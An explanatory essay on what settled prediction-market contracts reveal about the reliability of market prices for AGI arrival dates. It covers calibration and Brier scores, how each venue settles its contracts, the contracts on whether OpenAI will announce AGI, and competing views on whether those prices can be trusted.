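# What settled prediction markets on AI milestones say about market prices for AGI dates

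## How settled contracts can test the prices of open ones

A prediction market is an exchange where people trade contracts on future events. The usual contract pays one dollar if a stated event happens by a stated date, and nothing otherwise. Most of the trading is on sport, elections and cryptocurrency prices, but traders have also bet on artificial intelligence (AI), such as whether a model would win a gold medal at a mathematics olympiad, exceed a given score on a benchmark or be released to the public before a certain month. Many of these AI contracts have settled. The same exchanges list contracts on the arrival of artificial general intelligence (AGI), roughly an AI system that can do most intellectual work at least as well as people can, and most of these will stay open for years.

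An open contract has no outcome yet, so its price can't be checked against one. Anyone deciding whether to believe a market's price for an AGI date has to look at how that market priced past events, then judge how far that record applies to AGI dates.

### From a price to a probability

*False Consensus, Information Theory, and Prediction Markets* (2022) gives the example of a trader who thinks a party has a 70% chance of winning an election. She should be willing to pay anything under 70 cents for a contract that pays a dollar if the party wins. If enough traders agree with her, demand exceeds supply and the price rises. The contract on the other party works the same way, and the two prices should add up to a dollar because exactly one of the contracts will pay. Manifold, one of the venues relevant here, gives the example of a share that costs 50 cents on an event whose true chance is 60%,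 which earns its buyer ten cents on average. That profit attracts better-informed traders, whose buying raises the price until the profit is gone, which is why people commonly read a price of 70 cents as a 70% chance.

Reading a price as a probability is less secure when traders disagree. Manski (2006), in *Interpreting the Predictions of Prediction Markets*, considered traders who care only about expected profit and are each too small to move the price. In the simplest case they all stake the same sum, and the market clears when the price equals the share of traders who think the event is more likely than the price implies. At 30 cents, then, 30% of the traders put the chance above 30% and the rest put it below, but the price doesn't show how far above or below. The optimists' beliefs could be anywhere from 30% to 100% and the others' anywhere from zero to 30%, so the average belief could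 be as low as 9% or as high as 51%, with the price at the midpoint of that range.

Wolfers and Zitzewitz (2006), in *Interpreting Prediction Market Prices as Probabilities*, replied that in a broad class of models the price is usually close to the traders' mean belief, with a gap that depends on how much traders dislike risk and how widely their beliefs vary. If traders have logarithmic utility, meaning that each doubling of wealth is worth the same to them, the price equals their average belief weighted by budget. *Can Interest-Bearing Positions Solve the Long-Horizon Problem in Prediction Markets?* (2026) cites this result as the main theoretical support for treating prices as probabilities. Under this weighting, a trader with $900 who believes the probability is 20% and a trader with $100 who believes it is 80% produce a price of 26 cents, although their beliefs average 50%.

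All of this concerns how prices relate to traders' beliefs. A market price could exactly match the traders' average belief even if every one of them was wrong about AI. Testing whether prices match what happens requires settled contracts.

### Who trades, with what money, and who rules on the outcome

Kalshi is an American exchange supervised by the Commodity Futures Trading Commission, the federal derivatives regulator. Its traders use named accounts, face position limits, and stake dollars at prices between 1 and 99 cents. They pay a fee that peaks at about 1.75 cents per contract when the price is 50 cents. These details come from *Decomposing Crowd Wisdom* (Le, 2026), a study of 353 million trades on Kalshi and Polymarket.

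Kalshi decides outcomes itself. According to its help page *Market Outcomes*, each contract's terms name the rules and the source of information, and staff apply them once the contract has expired. A set of Kalshi contract terms also lets the company open a review at its sole discretion. DeFi Rate's *How Kalshi and Polymarket Settle Event Contracts (and Disputes)* reports that traders can ask for a settlement but cannot force one; a committee of the board can make binding rulings in disputed cases, and another rule lets Kalshi settle at the last traded price if it deems the outcome unresolvable. A contract settled at that price has no Yes or No to compare with its earlier prices, so it can't be used to test their accuracy. Such cases are rare on Kalshi as a whole, where Le found a definite answer for 98.6% of the contracts past their closing date.

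Polymarket also takes real money, but it runs on a blockchain and its traders use pseudonymous wallets. Outsiders decide how its questions resolve. According to Polymarket, anyone may propose an outcome by posting a bond, typically $750, and anyone else then has two hours to dispute it by posting the same amount. A dispute leads to a second proposal, and if someone disputes that too, holders of a crypto token named UMA vote on the answer after a debate of one or two days. The proposer of a wrong outcome loses the bond. Polymarket warns traders that the written rules decide the outcome, not the title, and it may publish clarifications after trading has begun if they don't change the question's basic intent.

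Manifold uses play money called mana. New users receive 1,000 mana and can buy more, but they can never turn it into cash. Manifold's rules let the creator of a market decide its outcome using personal judgement, and moderators overturn the decision only in exceptional circumstances. *Play Money And Reputation Systems*, an essay on the blog Astral Codex Ten, argues that users have a reason to trade carefully because their balance serves as a reputation score. Since users can buy mana, a large balance alone proves little, and the essay notes that Manifold addresses this by tying reputation to trading profits.

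A trader on any of the three venues is betting on a ruling. The ruling on an election almost always matches the event, but the ruling on a phrase such as "achieves AGI" may not, so the price also includes a guess about how Kalshi's staff, UMA's voters or one Manifold user will interpret the phrase.

Metaculus often appears beside these venues in articles about AGI dates, and its question on when AGI will arrive is one of its most cited. But it is a forecasting platform, and Metaculus' *Less Noise, More Truth* states that it is not a prediction market. Nobody there trades shares or stakes money on an outcome. Users submit probabilities, earn scores for accuracy and sometimes win prizes, while the site publishes a median that gives recent forecasts more weight. In one of its examples, forecasts of 80%, 60% and 20% produce a published figure of 60%. Only its administrators can resolve a question.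 A forecaster who thinks the median is badly wrong can submit a different number but cannot profit by trading against the crowd until the median moves. Metaculus' record is a useful comparison, but we cannot use it to judge whether market prices are sound.

### Scoring a set of settled contracts

Market prices are calibrated if they match how often events happen, so that about 30% of contracts priced at 30 cents resolve Yes. Manifold checks this by grouping past trades by price and counting outcomes. According to its *Calibration* page, every hour a program samples 2% of past trades on settled yes-or-no questions with at least 15 traders. It groups the trades by probability and plots each group's probability against the share of its questions that resolved Yes. If the market is perfectly calibrated, the points lie on the diagonal.

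The Brier score summarizes a venue's record as the average squared difference between each contract's price in dollars and its outcome (1 for Yes, 0 for No). Lower scores are better. A venue would score 0 only if it priced every Yes contract at $1 and every No contract at $0, and it would score 0.25 if it priced everything at 50 cents.

Take ten contracts, each at 30 cents, of which three resolve Yes. The three winners each contribute 0.7², or 0.49, and the seven losers each contribute 0.3², or 0.09. The total is 2.10 and the Brier score is 0.21. The venue has perfect calibration. It has also given no help at all in telling the three winners from the seven losers, and the Brier skill score exposes this:

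skill = 1 − Brier score / (base rate × (1 − base rate))

The base rate is the share of contracts that resolved Yes, here 0.3. The denominator is the Brier score that a forecaster would get by quoting the base rate every time, which is 0.3 × 0.7 = 0.21. The skill score is therefore 1 − 0.21/0.21 = 0. Nobody knows the base rate until the contracts settle, so a venue that gets the general level right has still achieved something. But the general level gives no information about any single contract beyond the average for the group.

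Suppose a second venue prices five of the same ten contracts at 60 cents and the other five at 1 cent, and all three winners are among those priced at 60 cents. Its calibration is about as good as the first venue's. Its Brier score is 0.12 and its skill score is 0.43, because its prices separated likely events from unlikely ones.

Calibration and skill also diverge in real markets. Political contracts on Kalshi were the worst calibrated of the six subject areas that Le compared, but had the best Brier score, 0.119 against 0.185 for sport. Le divides each score into a penalty for miscalibration, a credit for telling likely events from unlikely ones, and a remainder that depends only on the base rate. The penalty was 0.024 for politics and close to zero for sport, while the credit was 0.147 for politics and 0.063 for sport. The resulting skill scores are about 0.51 for politics and 0.25 for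 sport. Ranking the two by calibration alone would therefore put sport ahead, even though the political prices were more useful.

A Brier score is hard to interpret without the base rate. Manifold's site-wide score in early 2026 was 0.174, which would be a skill score of 0.30 if the base rate were 50% but roughly zero if it were 22%. It also can't be compared directly with the 0.108 that Metaculus reports for its community forecasts on questions that resolved in 2021, because the questions were different and some questions are easier than others. The score also depends on when prices are observed. An hour before settlement, most prices are near zero or a dollar, so almost any venue scores well. In a fair test, the horizon (the time between the observed price and the resolution) is fixed before the outcomes are examined.

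When prices are off, it helps to know in which way. The standard tool is a recalibration formula, which Le fits to past trades by logistic regression:

logit(P) = a + b · logit(p)

Here p is the market price, P is the estimated chance that a contract at that price resolves Yes, and logit(x) is the natural logarithm of the odds, x/(1 − x). If a is 0 and b is 1, prices need no correction.

The number b is the recalibration slope. If b is above 1, prices were too close to 50%, with unlikely events overpriced and likely ones underpriced, a pattern called the favourite-longshot bias. If b is below 1, prices were too extreme. Le estimated a slope of 1.83 for political contracts on Kalshi between two days and a month from closing. If a is zero, a price of 70 cents then corresponds to a probability of about 83%.

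The correction has a larger proportional effect at the low prices where long shots trade. A slope of 1.83 turns a price of 10 cents into a probability of about 2%, whereas a slope of 0.7 would give 18%.

The intercept, a, measures how far prices are consistently too high or too low across the whole range. It matters for AI contracts because traders who overestimate the pace of progress would overprice likely and unlikely milestones alike. With a slope of 1 and an intercept of −1, a price of 50 cents corresponds to a 27% chance and a price of 10 cents to 4%. Fitting only the slope would miss this error.

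The right correction varies by subject. In Le's data, contracts at 75 cents resolved Yes about 89% of the time in politics and 69% in weather. None of the six Kalshi categories is technology, so the slope for AI has to be estimated from settled AI contracts.

### Two uses of a precursor contract

A precursor contract is a bet on an AI event that people commonly see as a step towards AGI, such as a model reaching a certain benchmark score. Once the contract settles, people use it in two ways that are easy to confuse.

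One use of settled contracts is to test whether a venue's prices were accurate. Suppose a contract on a benchmark threshold stands at 20 cents six months before its deadline, and a model then passes the threshold. This alone proves little, since events with a 20% chance happen one time in five. If ten such contracts all resolved Yes, the venue's prices for AI progress would look far too low. The benchmark doesn't have to be related to general intelligence for this test to work, as long as the contract had a clear rule and a clear outcome.

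A settled contract can also be used as evidence about whether AGI is nearer. How strong that evidence is depends on what the benchmark measures and how much of the remaining distance to AGI it covers, which are questions about AI and not about markets. A result can therefore affect a venue's record without changing the outlook for AGI. If a venue priced a threshold at 95 cents and a model passed it, the venue would earn a good score, but nobody might learn much about AGI because everyone expected the result. If the venue mispriced a trivial stunt, the error would count against the venue but leave the outlook for AGI unchanged.

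The discussion below tests the venue by asking how well the markets priced milestones such as olympiad medals. This question doesn't depend on how much the medals reveal about progress toward AGI.

Even if a venue passes, the price of its AGI contract still depends on how that contract defines AGI, because there is no agreed definition. A contract may settle based on a company's announcement, a set of tests, or its creator's opinion. Two contracts with "AGI" in the title and the same deadline can therefore trade at very different prices without either price being wrong, and one can pay out while the other expires worthless.

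## Contracts on AGI itself, expired and open

The AGI contracts with the longest history depend on whether OpenAI announces that it has achieved AGI, not on whether anyone has built it. Polymarket has listed one for each of the years 2024, 2025 and 2026. The first two have expired, and the third runs through December 2026. Kalshi lists similar contracts with deadlines up to the end of 2029, and Manifold's users also bet on when AGI itself will arrive.

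### Expired contracts

The contract *OpenAI announces it has achieved AGI in 2025* would have paid if "OpenAI or an official representative of the company announces that it has created" AGI by 31 December 2025. The primary source for the ruling was official information from OpenAI, but "a consensus of credible reporting" also counted. About 1,000 traders made trades totaling $358,000. OpenAI made no such announcement, and the last trades priced Yes at a tenth of a cent, so the contract almost certainly expired as a No. In spring 2026, OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, still described himself as "basically 70 to 80% there" on AGI, according to R&D World's *OpenAI says 70% to AGI*.

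The contract for the previous year, *OpenAI announces it has achieved AGI in 2024?*, drew more money, with $907,000 traded. It opened on 30 December 2023 and settled No a year later. The most successful trader bet on No and made $47,000 from $114,000 of trades over 59 days. The biggest loser put $31,000 into Yes in seven trades and lost all of it.

Those figures give a rough idea of the price before the outcome was obvious. If the winning trader only bought No shares, a $47,000 profit on at most $114,000 of purchases means the trader paid an average of 71 cents or less per share, which would put Yes at 29 cents or more. The estimate could be well off, because Polymarket also lets traders create a Yes and a No share together for a dollar and sell the Yes. Still, profits of that size are hard to explain if Yes had traded at a few cents all year.

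Manifold's expired questions are much smaller. *Will OpenAI say GPT-5 is AGI?* was about whether OpenAI would make that claim when it released the model, and it stood at 9% when 12 people had traded. The market settled No on 8 August 2025, the day after the release, with 16 traders and 639 mana of volume, which is less than Manifold gives each new user to start with. It still qualifies for the site's calibration chart, which requires 15 traders.

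Two other Manifold questions, both with deadlines at the end of 2025, show how much wording affected prices. *Will OpenAI claim that it has achieved AGI in 2025?* began as a "low-confidence prediction" on the technology podcast Hard Fork. A single bet of 500 mana moved its price from 23% to 15%. *Will OpenAI hint at [read description] or claim to have AGI* also counted hints and traded at 25% to 32% in early 2025. The higher price makes sense because a claim would satisfy both questions, but a hint would satisfy only this one. A participant explained in the comments that such questions ask about statements because nobody outside OpenAI could settle the bet if the company built AGI and kept quiet.

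### Open contracts

Polymarket opened its current contract, *OpenAI announces it has achieved AGI before 2027?* (2025), on 28 October 2025. The wording is the same as in the 2025 contract apart from the date. By mid-May 2026, the price was about 14% and trading volume was $68,632. On 3 June, the price was 12% and the volume $78,330, according to *Will OpenAI announce it has achieved AGI before 2027?* (2026), a record kept by ClearMarket, a site that grades the clarity of contract rules.

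That is very little money for a price that people quote as the market's view of AGI. Another tracking page, Orrery's *OpenAI announces it has achieved AGI before 2027?*, shows $10 of trading over 24 hours in mid-May and a price rise of half a cent. By comparison, in January 2026 Astral Codex Ten's *Mantic Monday* described a $686,000 contract on how often Elon Musk would tweet that week. The Information, a technology news site, reported in late 2025 that bets on OpenAI's latest model had reached nearly $10 million. Low volume doesn't make a price wrong, but few informed traders have a reason to look for errors in it when they can win so little.

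Kalshi's rule is shorter. For the longest contract, it reads "If OpenAI announces that they have attained AGI" by 31 December 2029, followed by "Outcome verified from OpenAI". That wording and the Kalshi prices below come from *When will OpenAI achieve AGI?*, a listing of the Kalshi contracts by the crypto wallet Solflare. The prices date from about early April 2026. The Manifold figure comes from The Information's report.

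| Venue and deadline | What has to happen | Price | Date of price |
|---|---|---|---|
| Polymarket, end of 2026 | OpenAI or an official representative announces AGI | 12% | 3 June 2026 |
| Kalshi, end of 2026 | OpenAI announces AGI | 15% | April 2026 |
| Kalshi, end of 2027 | OpenAI announces AGI | 26% | April 2026 |
| Kalshi, end of 2029 | OpenAI announces AGI | 44% | April 2026 |
| Manifold, around 2036 | AGI arrives, from any developer | about 50% | late 2025 |

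The Kalshi prices had been slightly higher a few weeks earlier. Octagon AI, which publishes machine-written summaries of Kalshi's markets, listed them at 16%, 28% and 48% before mid-March. For the 2029 deadline, it listed Yes at 48 cents and No at 57 cents, which means someone selling Yes would have received about 43 cents. The price was therefore a range from 43 to 48 cents. April's 44% lies inside that range, so the apparent fall of four points may not reflect any change of opinion.

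The three Kalshi prices imply a chance for each period. In April, traders put 11 points on an announcement in 2027 and 18 points on one in 2028 or 2029. If OpenAI announces nothing in 2026, the chance for 2027 is 11 out of the remaining 85, or about 13%. If it announces nothing in 2027 either, the chance for the next two years is 18 out of 74, which is also about 13% a year. So the prices implied a roughly equal chance in each year, provided no announcement had come earlier. Someone who thinks AI capability will keep climbing towards a threshold might have expected the yearly chance to rise. But prices for distant deadlines also reflect the cost of tying up money for years, so the flat pattern may not be purely a forecast.

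Polymarket's price needs a similar adjustment for time. The Information found that prices on Kalshi and Polymarket implied an 11% to 15% chance that OpenAI would announce AGI in 2026, and Polymarket's price was still at 12% the following June, with seven months left. If the monthly chance had stayed constant, a price of 13% with thirteen months to go would have fallen to about 7%. Either traders had come to think an announcement was more likely in any given month, or too few were trading to bring the price down.

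### One remark under several rules

The wording of the contracts began to matter in September 2026. OpenAI had released GPT-6 Astra, which scored 62.7% or 99.9% on a test of unfamiliar interactive environments, depending on the software around the model, according to ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3*. Brockman then said he believed the company had reached AGI and that Astra marked the start of the "AGI era", according to Zero Hedge's *OpenAI President Declares The "AGI Era" Has Officially Begun*, which relays an Axios report. *Глава Nvidia заявив, що людство увійшло в епоху AGI*, from the Ukrainian news site UNIAN, gives a milder version, in which Brockman expects people to look back in a few years and call this moment the beginning of the AGI era.

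On Polymarket, a holder of Yes shares has a reasonable case. The president of OpenAI is an official representative on any ordinary reading, and reporting by an established outlet counts as evidence under the rule. A holder of No shares can argue that stating a belief is different from announcing that the company has created AGI, and that predicting how people will one day see a model is even further from an announcement. Polymarket's commentary on the contract, written before the remark, attributed the price to OpenAI's "decision to avoid any formal AGI declaration". But the rule, which UMA's token holders would have to apply in a dispute, does not include the word "formal".

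ClearMarket and Orrery had already disagreed about how clear the rule was. ClearMarket gave the wording a C, partly because it names several sources of information without explaining what happens if they conflict. Orrery rated the risk of a disputed outcome as low. Brockman's remark supports ClearMarket's grade, because the rule doesn't specify which source takes precedence if news reports carry the claim but OpenAI's own documents don't make it.

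Kalshi's wording is harder to satisfy with an interview. It mentions no representatives and relies on OpenAI for verification, and Kalshi's staff make the ruling. Manifold's question for 2025 was much easier to satisfy because it accepted a claim by "a top OpenAI executive, such as Sam Altman or Greg Brockman". If that question had covered 2026, Axios's version of the remark would very probably have settled it as Yes.

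So a trader who predicted Brockman's remark word for word could still have lost money by misjudging how a venue would interpret it. The prices in the table all predate the remark, so they can't show which interpretation traders preferred.

Claims by people outside OpenAI shouldn't count under any of these rules. Jensen Huang, the chief executive of the chip maker Nvidia, told the podcaster Lex Fridman in March 2026, "I think we've achieved AGI" (Jacobs 2026, *"We've achieved AGI," says Nvidia CEO*). Kalshi's price for an OpenAI announcement by the end of the year was 16% before that interview and 15% afterwards. Huang repeated the claim after Astra's release (Revell 2026, *Nvidia CEO Jensen Huang declares 'AGI has arrived'*). The headline of Benzinga's *Jensen Huang Saya AGI Has Arrived* (2026) then paired his claim with what "crypto bettors" expected OpenAI to announce, although his opinion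 doesn't affect how the contract settles.

### Announcements and capability

A contract on an announcement is only loosely a contract on AGI. A company may claim AGI too early, or it may build AGI and call it something else. The chance of an announcement by a given date is the sum of two terms:

P(announcement) = P(AGI) × P(announcement if AGI) + P(no AGI) × P(announcement if no AGI)

Two traders could both arrive at Polymarket's June price of 12% while disagreeing sharply about AI. Here "AGI" means that OpenAI has built a system that meets whatever definition the reader has in mind. The first trader might give AGI a 5% chance, with a 50% chance that OpenAI would announce it if it had it and a 10% chance that OpenAI would announce it if it didn't. That gives 2.5% plus 9.5%, so most of the price comes from the chance of a false announcement. The second trader might give AGI a 20% chance and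 agree on the 50%, but put the chance of a false announcement without AGI at only 2.5%. That gives 10% plus 2%.

The chance of a false or generous claim depends heavily on definitions. Fridman had asked Huang about an AI that could start, grow and run a technology company worth more than a billion dollars. Huang pointed out that Fridman hadn't required the company to last, and he put the odds of 100,000 AI agents building Nvidia at "zero percent". Gary Marcus, a cognitive scientist and prominent critic of the AI industry, replied to the September claims by asking for a clear definition and convincing evidence that Astra meets it. Polymarket and Kalshi require neither, so the contract pays if OpenAI makes the announcement, whatever definition it uses.

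OpenAI's reasons for announcing AGI or staying silent also affect the price. Jacobs notes that commercial terms at companies such as OpenAI and Microsoft depend on whether AGI has been "achieved". On Manifold, one commenter doubted that OpenAI would claim AGI in 2025 because it reportedly had to earn $100 billion in profits first. Another replied that a bare claim would be enough for the market to resolve YES. A change in such an agreement could move the price of a contract on an AGI announcement even if the technology had not changed.

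Manifold's arrival-date markets depend on the capability itself, which somebody must eventually judge. The Information reported that Manifold's traders gave even odds of AGI arriving before or after 2036, and that two Manifold markets had Google DeepMind as the favourite to get there first. If the chance of AGI from anyone is 50% by 2036, it should be lower by the end of 2029. OpenAI's share of that chance is less than half if Google DeepMind is ahead, so Manifold's traders would give OpenAI less than a 25% chance of being first by the end of 2029, assuming its share is the same for early dates as for late ones. Kalshi's traders put the chance of OpenAI announcing AGI by then at 44%, which shows how different the two questions are.

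The gap doesn't prove that either venue is wrong. OpenAI could reach AGI second and still announce it before 2030, or it could apply a looser definition than Manifold's users do. The prices also come from different months and different groups of traders, and only Kalshi's traders stake real money. Kalshi's 44% therefore can't be used to check Manifold's date, or the reverse.

Bond markets offer another comparison that doesn't depend on what OpenAI announces. Roytburg (2026), in *AGI is here, Nvidia CEO Jensen Huang has declared*, reported that investors had shrugged off the September claims, and cited economists who argue that imminent explosive growth should raise real interest rates. People who expect to be much richer soon have less reason to save, so borrowers have to offer them higher rates. But this only tests whether investors expect an economic boom, and an AI system could satisfy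 many definitions of AGI without quickly causing one.

### How little the expired contracts can test

The expired contracts with a known outcome all resolved No, as their low prices suggested, but this is weak evidence that the prices were accurate, because No is also the likely outcome when a low price is several times too high. Two independent contracts will both resolve No 81% of the time if each has a true 10% chance of resolving Yes, and 98% of the time if each has a true 1% chance. Two Nos therefore barely help to show whether a price of 10 cents was correct or ten times too high. Even ten independent contracts would all resolve No 35% of the time at the higher chance and 90% of the time at the lower.

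A Yes would be far more informative than a No. A Yes is ten times as likely if the true chance is 10% as if it is 1%, and it would take about 24 Nos to shift the odds as far in the other direction.

The usual scores don't help either. A contract priced at 10 cents that resolves No has an excellent Brier score of 0.01, but anyone who dismissed AGI altogether and quoted zero would have scored a perfect 0. The skill score is undefined because the base rate is zero when every contract resolves No, so the formula divides by zero. The recalibration slope can't be estimated either. A logistic regression on only No outcomes has no finite solution, because it can always fit the data better by pushing every estimated chance closer to zero.

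More contracts of the same kind would help only slowly. If 10 cents were the right price for each contract, it would take 29 Nos in a row before the run had less than a 5% chance of happening. At one contract a year, starting with the one for 2024, the 29th would expire at the end of 2052. Venues can list more companies and deadlines, but many of those contracts would settle on the same news, so they wouldn't count as separate tests.

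## Four views of what the record shows

In the first half of 2026, a bet on OpenAI announcing AGI by the end of that year cost about 13 cents on Polymarket and Kalshi, which makes that price a good test of how the four views differ in practice. The few AGI contracts that have expired can't show whether such a price is sound, so people who argue about it rely on settled contracts about olympiad medals, benchmark scores, driverless cars, and thousands of questions unrelated to AI. Some conclude that the price can be trusted, some that it is too low, some that it is too high, and some that the settled contracts are barely relevant to it.

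### Trust the prices

Scott Alexander, who writes the blog Astral Codex Ten, gives a bold version of this view in *Prediction Market FAQ*. He expects that in the long run, and in "ideal situations", prediction markets will be "at least as accurate as any other source of information". He writes that a reader who can't tell which of several experts to believe "should always trust a prediction market instead of any of them".

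According to Manifold, either markets beat the experts or "experts should be able to make a lot of money on them", and their trades would correct the prices. Traders use the same argument on each other. When one commented on Manifold's *Will an AI win a gold medal on International Math Olympiad* that they were "very confused why manifold is so confident in AI", another replied, "if you think they're overconfident then bet against them".

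Manifold applies the same reasoning to manipulation, since anyone who pushes a price away from the true probability offers everyone else a better bet. It cites a paper by the economist Robin Hanson, *A Manipulator Can Aid Prediction Market Accuracy*, which found no substantial effect of manipulation on average accuracy in historical and laboratory data. Manifold also reports that its calibration stops improving once a market has somewhere between 10 and 20 traders. By that standard, even the GPT-5 question, with 16 traders, was large enough.

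Some researchers already use market prices as a substitute for the truth. The 2026 thesis *Reinforcement Learning for LLM-based Event Forecasting* calls prediction markets "currently the most accurate method we have for calibrated probability forecasts". Where it doesn't use actual outcomes, it treats market prices as the best approximation of the true probabilities. *Forecasting AGI* compares what prediction markets and Metaculus imply about when AGI might arrive.

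The best-documented defence of a crowd's record on AI comes from Metaculus, whose staff were responding to a claim that its forecasts on yes-or-no AI questions were "near chance". On 64 such questions, the community's Brier score was 0.207, compared with 0.25 for forecasting 50% every time. But a constant 50% forecast is easy to beat. If 29% of the questions had resolved Yes, forecasting 29% every time would have scored about 0.206. Since nobody trades on Metaculus, its record supports the idea that crowds can forecast AI but not the argument that the chance to profit makes market prices accurate.

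*The AI Superforecasters Are Here* reports a claim by the founder of an AI forecasting startup that his system turned $35 into $2 million on Kalshi in seven months. If the story is true, people with better forecasts do trade against bad prices, as Manifold expects. It also means that Kalshi's prices were wrong often enough for someone to multiply a stake more than 50,000 times. Even if traders eventually correct such errors, that is little help to someone who has to rely on today's price.

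Manifold's own examples also fall short of Alexander's claim, because they include at least one source that did better. The company says it beat real-money markets on the 2022 American midterm elections and was "almost as accurate as FiveThirtyEight", a site that forecast elections from polls.

Someone who trusts prices would read 13 cents as a 13% chance and not trade the contract. Alexander points out that you want neither to buy nor to sell only when you think the price is right. A person with a hunch of 2% or 40% would have to bet on it or give it up.

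### Prices lag behind progress

After the 2025 mathematics olympiad, some traders argued that people misjudge how quickly AI systems master a benchmark because they think about how long a person would take to improve as much. On an olympiad paper, a model's current score might suggest a talented student and the score it needs might suggest a future professor, so the gap looks like years of work. But a model that already solves 30% of the problems can evidently do problems of that type, and its developers may only need more of the same training to reach 80%. The time this takes depends on how fast scores have been rising.

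This suggests a simple trading rule of buying Yes on benchmarks where the best score is already above 10% and your own estimate is higher than the market's. The olympiad is weaker support for the rule than it seems. AI systems reached gold shortly after the price had slid to about 26%, but part of that price reflected the risk that no AI company would make a serious attempt. Traders had heard little about anyone trying, and they could have judged the models correctly while misjudging the companies' plans.

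Another argument is based on how prices for AGI dates change over time. According to *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (2026), a review of research on AGI timelines, market forecasts often move quickly to earlier dates after a major model release. If they moved earlier after almost every release and never drifted back, anyone could have profited by buying before each one, and the prices before those releases must have been too low. The jumps would be ordinary reactions to news if forecasts drifted back to later dates in the quiet months between releases.

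Fast progress shows that traders were too cautious, and their prices too low, only if it was faster than they expected. Epoch AI's *How well did forecasters predict 2025 AI progress?* observes that AI papers routinely call progress fast, but that few people say exactly how fast it was or whether anyone predicted it.

Someone who holds this view would buy Yes at 13 cents. If the true chance were 25%, each share would earn 12 cents on average, almost doubling the stake. The reasoning fits contracts on capability better than contracts on announcements, because a rapid rise in scores doesn't oblige OpenAI to claim AGI. It also doesn't account for a contract's detailed terms. One trader who applied the rule to ARC-AGI-2, a test of abstract puzzles, later discovered that the contract counted only entries eligible for a prize, which ruled out the leading commercial models.

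### Traders expect too much too soon

Vitalik Buterin, a co-founder of the cryptocurrency Ethereum, looks for markets in "crazy mode" and bets that "crazy things won't happen". DL News' *How Vitalik Buterin made $70,000 on Polymarket* reports that this earned him $70,000 in a year. The strategy works if people enjoy betting on dramatic events enough to overpay for them.

Traders often bet against Elon Musk's promises. *People Are Making Thousands on Betting Websites* (Small, 2026) describes one trader, David Bensoussan, who won bets that Musk wouldn't found a political party and that Tesla would miss its end-of-2025 deadline for unsupervised self-driving software. It says he made more than $36,000 on 12 bets, but Gizmodo's *Betting Against Elon Musk’s Predictions on Polymarket* gives that figure as the amount at stake, so his profit may have been much smaller. According to Futurism's *Calling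 the Bluff*, Bensoussan told NBC News that Musk has "a solid fan base". Sellers need fans like these to buy overpriced contracts, and contracts without them may not be overpriced at all.

Gizmodo extends the argument to AGI. Musk had claimed that his company xAI would achieve it by the end of 2026, and Gizmodo told readers, "You can pretty safely assume that won't happen". One reason it gave was that most of the industry had stopped using AGI as a measure of progress. That reason looks weaker since Brockman's and Huang's claims of September 2026. Gizmodo listed Musk's promises about driverless cars and humanoid robots as further chances to bet against him.

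Some academic research supports the view that traders are too hopeful. *Crowds Believe in You* (2026) found that online prediction markets overestimate how often people achieve their own goals. A contract on OpenAI announcing AGI is loosely similar, because AGI is the company's goal. But the study concerned individuals, and when it compared these markets with others by the same creators, the difference one day after opening was only 1.8 percentage points and not statistically significant. *Are Manifold prediction markets well-calibrated?* reports that prices on Manifold cluster around 50% three days after a question opens, and that near the end more prices are close to zero than close to 100%. That pattern would fit early prices that were too high.

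Doubts about AI itself can lead to the same trade. *OpenAI's o3 model scores 3% on the ARC-AGI-2 benchmark* argued that failing such a test shows a system isn't AGI, although passing wouldn't show that it is. It urged readers to watch that leaderboard and later the one for ARC-AGI-3. The low scores that supported this argument are now out of date, because GPT-6 Astra has scored higher on ARC-AGI-3.

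A cruder version of the view relies on the base rate. Sterling Crispin, an artist and former Apple researcher, published a program that only buys No on Polymarket, under the slogan "Why predict the future when 73.4% of all Polymarkets resolve as No?" The figure is about right, but Protos' *This bot only bets ‘No’ on Polymarket* reports that the program loses money. Frequent No outcomes make the strategy profitable only if traders have underpriced No. If the program pays 75 cents for No on contracts that resolve No 73.3% of the time, it gains 25 cents when they resolve No and loses 75 cents when they resolve Yes, for an average loss of about 1.7 cents a share.

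Crispin's program wouldn't trade the AGI contract, because it pays at most 65 cents for No, and with Yes at 13 cents, No costs about 87. Someone who knew only Polymarket's base rate would think Yes was underpriced. Selling Yes requires a reason specific to AGI, such as the industry's record of missed promises.

A trader who has such a reason would buy No at 87 cents and earn 13 cents, a return of 15%, if OpenAI made no announcement. One loss would wipe out the profit from almost seven wins. A remark like Brockman's might cause that loss if UMA's voters decided it counted.

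### The record hardly bears on AGI

An essay in Asterisk (2026) examines whether prediction markets produce useful information. Its author, a former chief technology officer of Metaculus, has long been optimistic about such markets, but now runs FutureSearch, a startup that provides AI forecasters and could benefit if readers lose faith in prediction markets. The author started with about 194,000 contracts on Kalshi and Polymarket from January 2024 to March 2026, removed sport, cryptocurrency prices, entertainment and other categories judged never useful, then sorted the rest and kept 6,797 that might help someone make a decision.

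The review's author found only dozens of AI contracts, with $25 million traded on which companies would have the best models on given dates, and called them "too low-quality to be useful to anyone making a decision". Kalshi's weekly contract on the best AI, for example, covers too short a period to guide anyone's plans. It also uses rankings from Arena, where people vote on models' answers, and the author says AI experts don't consider those rankings a credible measure. Even if a venue priced that contract perfectly every week, this wouldn't show that it could forecast AGI.

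The essay's main warning comes from Covid-19. In 2021, Kalshi listed weekly contracts on case numbers and vaccinations, the kind of regular, specific question that experts had asked for. They attracted an average of $8,000 each. A contract on whether Germany's weekly cases would exceed 35,000 in late December traded at 3% a week before the Omicron variant hit, and resolved Yes. A single miss at 3% proves little, but the author says there were several big misses.

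The essay also reports that heavier trading went with better accuracy among contracts that ran for at least 90 days, about a quarter of the sample. The link was not statistically significant for shorter contracts. AGI contracts are long, so this finding seems to count against the thinly traded ones. But by June, trading volume on Polymarket's contract for 2026 was almost ten times the Covid average and well above $42,000, which the essay gives as the recent median for useful contracts. Dismissing its price because of low volume would mean dismissing most of the other useful contracts too.

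Academic sceptics put more weight on how long a question takes to settle. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* accepts that markets have "strong calibration track records on well-specified, short-term questions", but questions whether this helps when settlement takes decades, because traders' money stays locked up until then. It also warns that people with a stake in AI companies could distort prices to influence the public story about AI, and that thin, long-running markets are especially easy to manipulate. Hanson would reply that traders can profit by correcting manipulated prices, but few people will bother when the profit is small and years away.

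The review also argues that a contract needs a target someone can check, and that such targets tend to be narrower and easier to reach than the broad definitions in expert surveys. Markets will therefore tend to give earlier dates than surveys. The prices could still be right, but they would be for something less than what most readers mean by AGI.

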